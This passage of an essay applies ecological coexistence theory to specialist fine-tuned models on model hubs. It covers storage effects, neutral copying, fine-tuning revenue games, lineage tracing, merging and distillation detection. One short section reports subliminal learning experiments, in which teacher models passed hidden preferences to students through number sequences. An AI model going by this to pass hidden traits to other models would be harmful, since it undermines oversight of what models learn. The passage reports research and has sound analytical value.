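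Johnson, Godoy and Hastings (2022), in *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure*, list what the storage effect requires. Species must respond differently to changing conditions. Conditions that favour a species must also change how much competition it faces, usually because a common species becomes crowded in its own good times. Finally, the harm from competition must depend on the conditions. When species are otherwise alike, the benefit to a rare one is

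−*ζ*(1 − *ρ*)*θ*

Here *ρ* measures how closely the species' responses to conditions match, *θ* measures how strongly good conditions increase competition, and *ζ* measures how conditions and competition combine, and is negative if competition does less harm when conditions are bad. If the species respond identically, *ρ* is 1 and the benefit disappears.

A long-lived adult stage or a seed bank can meet the last requirement, but Johnson and colleagues show that such a stage is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their model of floating algae has a storage effect with no resting stage. They also found that water and the number of competing seedlings interact in the required way among annual plants in a Spanish grassland, and this result did not rely on a persistent seed bank.

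Cheap storage on a hub keeps a model available but not in use, and a model that nobody runs holds no slots. A good year adds seeds to a seed bank, but the hub holds the same file whether the model gained ten users that year or ten thousand. An unused model can return only if conditions favour it over newer ones and someone looks for it.

A price rise or a new privacy rule could create such conditions by making an old local model attractive again. Open weights help because the model stays available, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that companies typically stopped serving a version of a hosted model after 16 months. But much of the change in demand probably affects all models together, which would make *ρ* high.

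Good evidence would be a set of specialists that repeatedly lost and regained users, at different times and without new versions. The IBM base models that developers ignored for months before fine-tuning them do not qualify, because that was a late first adoption, not a recovery.

### Chance and copying

Specialists may not need an advantage to persist. Neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell developed in 2001, treats all competing species as equally good at surviving and reproducing. Their numbers drift up and down through random births and deaths. Each species eventually dies out, but new ones keep appearing, so many can exist at any time.

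Copying can produce the same pattern among models. Imagine *N* slots and equally good models. Whenever a slot becomes vacant, its user tries a brand-new model with a small probability *ν*, and otherwise copies a random other user. In the long run, the chance that two random users run the same model is about

1/(1 + *Nν*)

With 10,000 slots and a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying something new, this is 1/11, or about 9%. Use is as concentrated as if 11 equally popular models shared the market, even though no model is better than any other.

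A few dominant models and a long tail are therefore weak evidence for any mechanism. Adler and colleagues make the same point about species: neutral and niche models can produce very similar patterns of abundance. They recommend comparing a species' growth rate with its share of the community. Growth that slows as the share rises is a sign of stabilization, whereas a neutral community shows no such relationship.

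If people choose popular models more often than their share of use would predict, rare models do worse than in the neutral case. Suppose two models have 80% and 20% of slots, and new users choose in proportion to the square of those shares. The smaller model then gets only about 6% of new users, so its share shrinks. Such copying can keep a famous specialist in use for years, but it makes an obscure one less likely to persist.

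Quality seems to matter somewhat. Kahana and colleagues showed that the most popular models were far from random choices, though they were not the best. In the Llama family, a model picked at random averaged 60.1% on a mixed set of tests, the best official release scored 71.3%, and the best model of all scored 74.7%. People who stuck with an official release, perhaps because they trusted the developer's name, therefore got most of the available improvement. Kahana and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to missing information.

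*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found almost no correlation between a model's popularity and its performance, and suggested that people might choose models for their visibility or familiar design. It also noted that a model can score well on a benchmark and still not meet most users' needs.

To test whether specialists become popular through copying or quality, a hub could divide users at random into several groups and show each group only its own download counts. Luck and copying would be the likely cause if different specialists became popular in different groups. If the same ones became popular in every group, users would be responding to something about the models themselves.

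### When both makers profit

In all of these explanations, models compete for users, but the company behind a general model may want others to specialise it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a company that makes a general model (the generalist) and a company that adapts it to one field (the specialist). The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist then decides how good to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

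In a simple version, revenue equals the final quality, *q*₁. The generalist brings quality to *q*₀ and receives a share *δ* of the revenue. Costs rise with the square of each improvement, so the profits are

Generalist: *δq*₁ − *k*₀*q*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*q*₁ − *k*₁(*q*₁ − *q*₀)²

where *k*₀ and *k*₁ set how expensive improvement is for each company. To find what each will do, start with the last move. The specialist improves the model until further work would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which happens at an improvement of (1 − *δ*)/(2*k*₁). The generalist, anticipating this, chooses *q*₀ = *δ*/(2*k*₀).

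Suppose the specialist can improve the model at half the generalist's cost, with *k*₀ = 1 and *k*₁ = 0.5. If the generalist keeps all the revenue, the specialist makes no improvements, quality is 0.5 and the generalist earns a profit of 0.25. If the generalist gives up a third of the revenue, quality rises to 0.67, and the generalist's profit rises to 0.33 while the specialist's is 0.17. Giving up a third maximises the generalist's profit, so it would choose to share even if it could dictate the terms.

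A generalist with all the bargaining power keeps everything if the specialist's costs are at least as high as its own, but a specialist can normally refuse a bad deal. The main result is that, for a broad class of costs and revenues, there are agreements under which both companies contribute and neither could gain without the other losing. Most standard bargaining rules lead to sharing, even when one company's costs are much higher.

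With several fields, the game also predicts where specialists will appear. Laufer and colleagues divide potential adopters into three groups:

- **Contributors** improve the general model before selling it.
- **Free-riders** sell it as it is.
- **Abstainers** don't enter the market.

A company contributes if it can enter the field profitably and a little extra work on the model would earn more than it costs. If entry is profitable but improvement isn't, the company free-rides, using the general model without improving it. A company that would lose money at first may still contribute if enough improvement would make its product profitable. A field may therefore lack specialists because the general model is already good enough, or because no one can make a profitable product from it.

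This relationship is partly what ecologists call mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. Under the trade-off, the generalist loses any slot that the specialist takes, but in the game it earns money from the specialist's customers. The two companies can still be rivals, because the specialist may also win customers who would otherwise have paid for the general model directly.

The game fits paid licences better than free downloads, because a generalist in the game that receives no revenue invests nothing, so no base model would exist. Yet Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they adapted. Developers who give weights away must expect some other benefit, such as cloud customers, outside improvements or a larger community.

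*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) extends the idea by letting the generalist choose how open to make its model before specialists adapt it. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), openness lowers the cost of adapting a model but can also make rival models easier to use, because customers can take their experience with them. A generalist may therefore restrict openness to keep customers from switching. The skills that help specialists last may also make them less likely to stay with one base model.

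Each company can also leave work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models companies that invest in safety as well as performance. A weak safety rule that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe, because the generalist invests less in safety and relies on the specialists to meet the minimum. Suitable rules for both can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

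The game explains why companies make specialists, but not how long people use them, because it ends when the product goes on sale and no better general model arrives later in it. A test would be whether specialists disappear or move to another base when a developer changes its fees or licence while model quality stays the same.

### Specialists from identical learners

The explanations so far start with models or companies that already differ. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, asked whether competition could turn identical learners into specialists. The learners were eight simple forecasting programs, not language models, and each could choose among five forecasting methods. They worked with real data from six fields, including weather, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions were sorted into four or six types, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme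 weather.

In each of 500 rounds, the simulation drew a type of condition, every learner picked a method, and the learner with the best result won. Only the winner updated its estimates of which methods worked, and its preference for that condition also grew. A few lucky early wins could therefore lead a learner to specialise in, say, rainy weather.

Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a learner that favours all conditions equally, to 1, for a learner that favours only one. Over 30 trials in each field, the average was 0.747, compared with 0.127 when learners picked methods at random. But the main version gave learners a bonus in their preferred condition, and the average was only 0.329 without it. More than half of the specialisation therefore depended on a direct reward for specialising.

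Li concludes that competition alone is sufficient, but the experiment doesn't isolate competition because, as Li acknowledges, it has no comparison in which several learners update their beliefs without competing. Li also offers a proof that identical learners always have a reason to separate when there are more learners than conditions. But the proof lowers the number of learners in a niche when another learner moves there, although the move should raise it by one. With two learners in each of four equally valuable niches, a learner that moved would share with two others instead of one, so it would do better to stay.

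The simulation still shows that small random differences can grow into a division of labour. Together, the learners used 87% of the available methods and performed 26.5% better, on average across fields, than a population in which every learner used the single best method. This supports niche partitioning as a possible origin of specialists.

Li's simulation can't show that specialists survive in a real market. It has no users who must find a model, pay for it or give up another one. Losing learners never disappear, no new ones enter, and Li fixed the conditions in advance. No learner starts out better than the rest, so the simulation has no equivalent of a powerful new general model. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) adds some of the missing user behaviour. Groups of users move towards learners that make fewer errors for them, and the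 learners retrain on data from their current users. A simulation of open model derivatives would also need search, switching costs and new releases.

### What would tell the mechanisms apart

Several mechanisms could operate at once. For example, a company might make legal models because it shares in the revenue, release new ones often enough to replace those that fall out of use, and gain users because lawyers copy each other. The most useful data would be a record of the same slots over time, showing which model each one used, for what task, and why it switched models.

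| Mechanism | Prediction | Data that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Niche partitioning | A specialist grows when rare, and its slots differ from the generalist's in task or constraints | Growth at different shares of use, with the task, hardware, price and privacy needs of each slot |
| Continual supply | Individual specialists decline, but new ones replace them | Use of existing specialists after developers stop making new ones |
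| Storage effect | Different models do well at different times and keep some of their gains | Several years of use, showing repeated recoveries without new versions |
| Chance and copying | Equally good models have different fates, and popularity attracts users | Random groups of users who each see only their own group's download counts |
| Mutual benefit | Specialists appear where both makers gain, and leave when the terms get worse | Numbers of specialists and their choice of base before and after a change in fees or licence |

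## Where does the comparison with biological lineages fail?

Most of these explanations come from ecology, where organisms inherit their traits from their parents with occasional random changes. Derivatives also inherit much of what their base model could do, but developers choose what to change, combine several parent models, copy abilities between unrelated models and rebuild old specialists on new bases. Some of these differences hardly affect the trade-off's predictions, but others change what it means for a specialist to survive.

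### Siblings are more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance across the family trees in their survey of 1.86 million models. They treated a model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata is the structured text that the hub stores about a model, such as its licence, task, languages and software library. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one per term, with rarer terms counting for more. If *v* and *w* are the lists for two models, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

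similarity = (*v* · *w*)/(|*v*| |*w*|)

It is 1 if the two models use the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common.

Among fine-tuned models, members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models with the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent. Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern with two other similarity measures, and when they compared model cards instead of metadata.

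Random mutation would produce the reverse. Suppose each child changes a particular trait with probability *μ*. It then matches its parent with probability 1 − *μ*. If there are many possible new values, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which has probability (1 − *μ*)². With *μ* at 0.2, that is 80% for parent and child and 64% for siblings. If every change leads to the same new value, siblings also match when both have changed, so the probability is

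(1 − *μ*)² + *μ*²

or 68%. This is higher than 1 − *μ* only if *μ* is above one half. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, most children must change, and in the same direction.

Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 cases, and tasks in 23%. By this calculation, neither changes often enough to explain the resemblance between siblings, unless the changes are concentrated in certain families. Other metadata probably accounts for much of it. For example, some training software fills in metadata automatically, so models made with the same tool can have the same tags. The result also mostly describes large families, because a parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 sibling pairs and a parent with two supplies one.

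The weights show the opposite pattern. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 language models in 16 families and found that fine-tuning the same parent for different purposes usually moved its weights in almost perpendicular directions. If two changes are equally large, the parent and its two children form a right-angled triangle, and the siblings are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their parent. Siblings can therefore have similar descriptions and quite different weights. This doesn't mean that the changes were random, because most directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

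### What the changes show about specialisation

Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the licence changes from parent model to child. About 84% of the changes followed this order, broadly from commercial and other restrictive licences to permissive and "copyleft" ones. (Copyleft licences let people share and adapt a work if they keep the same terms.) Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. The most common replacements for it were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such rules. Some developers who made the switch may have broken the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement, but the same pattern would appear if developers never read the original licence.

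Changes of task were even more consistent, with 95% following a single order. That order runs from extracting features from raw text or speech, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that this order reflects the stages of building a machine-learning system.

The drop in the number of languages from base to derivative, mentioned earlier, fits the idea that derivatives occupy narrower niches. But the shift is overwhelmingly towards English, which suggests that many derivatives crowd into the same niche, and this would increase competition between siblings.

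Model metadata records only what publishers declare. A developer who fine-tunes a twelve-language model on English text may list only English, even if the model still answers in the other eleven. Metadata can't show whether a derivative does its task better than its parent, which abilities it has lost, or whether anyone uses it.

The family trees also leave out most models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent. They also reported that over 60% had no model card, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%, so the two studies must have counted differently. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards were far more common among models with known relatives, so their trees probably describe the better-documented part of Hugging Face.

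### Developers choose what to change

Mutations arise regardless of which niches are empty, but a developer can look for a gap before starting work. Miller and colleagues drew colonization rates at random when they found that about half the species in a pool survive, so that fraction may not apply to models. More than half of the models could survive if developers aim for empty niches, and fewer than half might if they all imitate the same popular model.

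Developers can also improve a model's chances after releasing it. If a specialist spreads too slowly, its developer can write a clearer model card or publish a compressed copy without retraining it. The equations can still be used to work out which models survive at given rates, but those rates may change as soon as a developer notices a problem.

### Merged models have several parents

Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction. But a merged model can have a dozen parents, and the developer decides how much each contributes. In a method called task arithmetic, the developer starts with a base model *W*₀ and fine-tuned versions *W*₁ to *Wₙ*, and calculates

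*W* = *W*₀ + *λ*[*α*₁(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + … + *αₙ*(*Wₙ* − *W*₀)]

Each difference, such as *W*₁ − *W*₀, is the change fine-tuning made to the weights. The *α* values set each parent's contribution, and *λ* scales the total. A negative *α* subtracts what a parent learned, which has no equivalent in sexual reproduction.

Merging normally works only if all the parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains. Similarly, animals normally breed only within their species. Some methods can align models from different bases, but the usual need for a shared base makes it less likely that merging will eventually join nearly all the hub's family trees into one, as Laufer and colleagues suggest it could.

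Merging affects the trade-off mainly because one merged model could take over the slots of several specialists. An ability could also survive in a merged model after people have stopped using the original specialist.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested whether merging ordinary public fine-tunes produces a better all-round model. The study used four base models with 12 fine-tuned versions each, merged between two and 12 versions at a time, and tried six methods on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and its average gain was generally under 1%. Merging a random selection of specialists is therefore a poor way to make a strong generalist. But these were broad benchmarks, and earlier work cited in the paper found that merged models could keep much of each parent's skill in its own field.

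### Abilities can pass between unrelated families

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which doesn't need to share any weights with it. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from unrelated species, but the trade-off model has no such exchange, so a species' abilities disappear when it dies out. A generalist's developer could train on a specialist's answers and then win its slots, which would shrink the specialist's *h*. A specialist's developer can also train on the answers of a stronger generalist.

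Distillation already makes ancestry hard to establish. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe the lineages of modern models as "heavily entangled". To test a way of identifying teachers, they trained 24 students from four base models, three teachers and two sets of questions. They kept the 19 students that improved on their base. For each candidate teacher, they then calculated

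score = *ℓ*ᵣ − *ℓ*ₛ

where *ℓ*ₛ is the student's average error in predicting the teacher's answers and *ℓ*ᵣ is the error of an earlier version of the same model. The score is high if training made the student much better at predicting that teacher. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Using the student's error alone mostly failed, because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict.

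The test covered only students that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training. It also requires an earlier version of the student that had little or no exposure to the teacher, which may be hard to find if developers have been distilling from one another's models for years.

Shared descent still affects how easily some traits pass between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teacher models to favour a particular animal, then trained student models on number sequences the teachers had written. When teacher and student started as copies of the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points more than in the controls. When teacher and student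 had different architectures, only 14% of students exceeded every control, typically by 2.5 points. Hidden traits can therefore cross between families, but pass much more easily between close relatives, at least in models this small.

### Copying costs almost nothing

In plants, the trade-off can arise because a plant that makes more seeds has less food to put in each. But a hub can distribute any number of copies of a model without making the model worse, so copying doesn't prevent the best model from also spreading fastest. If it did spread fastest, it would exclude weaker models from every slot that suits it.

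A better model may still spread less if it needs a larger machine or does only one task, because fewer slots suit it. But the models would then coexist by occupying different slots, and the trade-off was meant to explain coexistence in identical ones.

### An abandoned model can return

The delayed extinctions that follow habitat loss need not be final for models. A model with no users can come back into use if someone has kept a copy, much like the dormant seeds discussed earlier. Developers can also keep making derivatives of an old base long after its successors appear.

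Conditions would still have to improve first, and someone would have to know the model exists. Horwitz and colleagues call undocumented models "lost". They argue that organisations waste resources retraining existing models they can't find. Developers have trained tens of thousands of models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes peacocks, but a search of Hugging Face for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 results.

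### The same speciality on a new base

A developer who has kept the training data and the recipe can repeat the training on a newer base. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built the same family tree from three different base models. From each base, they trained one model on mathematics problems and another on summarising, then trained two more from each of those, one to turn data into text and one to translate. But repeating a recipe doesn't always succeed. In the experiment by Rawat and colleagues, five of the 24 students did no better than their base.

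IBM's Granite Guardian, the risk detector described earlier, is a commercial example. IBM made Guardian 4.1 from Granite 4.1, so the hub's family trees show it as a descendant of that base model, not of an older Guardian. But a user who needs to detect risks would see it as the next version of Guardian.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also moved a speciality to a newer base. It trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its much larger R1 model, then trained an 8-billion-weight model from the later Qwen3 generation to imitate an updated R1. The training examples therefore changed along with the base. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examines both models.

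There are several ways to define the lineage in cases like these:

| Lineage | What its members have in common | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each model starts from the weights of an earlier one | Nobody makes further derivatives |
| Dataset | Developers train each model on largely the same examples | The examples are lost or out of date |
| Recipe | Developers make each model by the same procedure | Developers adopt a different procedure |
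| Community | The same people make or use each model in turn | The group breaks up or loses interest |

Guardian's successive versions form a lineage because they share a maker and a purpose. The "nomadic" groups that Choksi and colleagues described move from one release to the next, so the community links those releases into a lineage. A new model doesn't have to inherit weights from the old one in either case.

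For the same user behaviour, the model can predict either extinction or persistence, depending on whether the lineage is defined as a single version or as the whole speciality. Suppose users move to a specialist's next version after a year on average, and give up the speciality altogether after five years on average. The monthly loss rate is 1/12 + 1/60 = 0.1 for a single version and 1/60, or about 0.017, for the speciality. If the colonization rate is 0.08, the version dies out, while the speciality settles at 1 − 0.017/0.08, or about 79% of the slots that suit it, if it has no rivals and users can find it easily.

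The right definition depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether hospitals will still have a German medical model in five years should track the speciality, while someone checking a licence or a security flaw should track the weights. For example, Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attacks designed for a base model work better on its fine-tuned versions than attacks designed for unrelated models.

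### How well can researchers trace descent?

When publishers don't name a model's parent, researchers can often identify it from the weights. In an early demonstration, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family graph with more than 500 models.

Li and colleagues can usually tell which of two related models is the parent by adding a third member of the family. The directions from the parent to two of its children are almost perpendicular. The directions from one child to the parent and to its sibling are more alike, because both lead back towards the parent. If the two children were equally far from the parent in exactly perpendicular directions, the cosines of these angles would be 0 and 0.71. The averages for real models were 0.02 and 0.55.

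This test identified the right parent in 95.3% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the 2024 method's rule. But it requires knowing beforehand that the models belong to the same family, and it does not cover merges between families. Li and colleagues also took the correct answers from publishers' metadata, so any mistakes in that metadata would affect the score.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that can identify a model's parent by downloading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that is about 15 gigabytes in full. In the main test, the tool picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models, and it made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one merge, it estimated contributions of 37%, 35% and 29%, while the developer's published figures were 36%, 34% and 30%.

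These are good results from a small test. To break down a merge, the tool needs a list of possible parents, and it gives misleading proportions if the list omits the true ones. Someone who deliberately rearranged a model's weights could also defeat most of its checks. As Bin Adil and Aamir point out, no method based on weights can detect distillation, because the student copies none of the teacher's weights.

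Descent is harder to trace without access to the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that a method using only models' outputs assigned 59.5% of 163 models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance. For image generators, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.46 between models' distance in the family tree and differences in their outputs.

Ogawa and colleagues tried to identify each model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to given answers. They identified 74% of parents when they had the examples used in training, and 56% when they had only similar examples. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of their trees. They knew which model was the root and which tasks the developers had trained on, and their trees had no merges or missing members. Few model families on a hub meet all those conditions.

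### Does ancestry predict performance?

A model's family links can help predict its benchmark results. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted results for 2,934 models. Their main method, which combined some known results with each model's family links, produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.579 with the true results. A method that used features such as size and architecture instead of family links reached 0.256. Simply averaging the results of a model's close relatives gave 0.523.

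Averaging relatives was less useful within a single family. Among derivatives of Qwen 2.5 7B, it gave a correlation of 0.367, compared with 0.719 for the main method and 0.460 for the method without family links. These figures are uncertain because the test covered only 18 models. Ancestry can separate a strong family from a weak one, but it is less useful for identifying the best sibling.

Some abilities seem to stay closer to the parent's than others. In the Qwen family, the average score of a model's relatives predicted its specialised scientific knowledge moderately well (0.433) but its instruction-following poorly (0.175). Tamura and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning and merging change how well a model follows instructions more than they change its specialised knowledge. If so, a specialist built on an old base may keep much of that base's knowledge even after fine-tuning, which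 gives its developer a reason to rebuild it on a newer one.

### Is the analogy worth keeping?

The competition-colonization equations don't depend on genes or descent, which is the best argument for keeping the analogy. They include only slots, occupants, and the rates at which occupants arrive, leave and replace each other. Designing, merging and distilling models doesn't make the equations wrong, as long as researchers define what counts as the same occupant. Biologists face similar complications because bacteria exchange genes and plants hybridise, but they still find family trees useful.

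The analogy has also led to useful research. Without it, Laufer and colleagues might not have compared siblings with parents. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats knowledge as something like genes, which a child partly inherits and partly loses. To check a claimed parent, its method tests whether the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge that fine-tuning changed add up to the parent's knowledge.

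Critics could reply that the analogy leaves out the people who make the decisions. IBM decides whether there will be another Guardian, whereas no one chooses how many seeds a species produces. Economics can explain IBM's decision by its costs and expected benefits, without reference to lineages. A single company can also change the prospects of thousands of derivatives at once by altering a licence or ending support for a base model.

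The analogy can also mislead people into judging a model's success by its number of descendants. A biological lineage ends if it has no offspring, but people can keep using a model that has no derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that compressed copies and adapters were far less likely than fine-tuned models to have derivatives of their own, yet a compressed copy may be the version that most people run.
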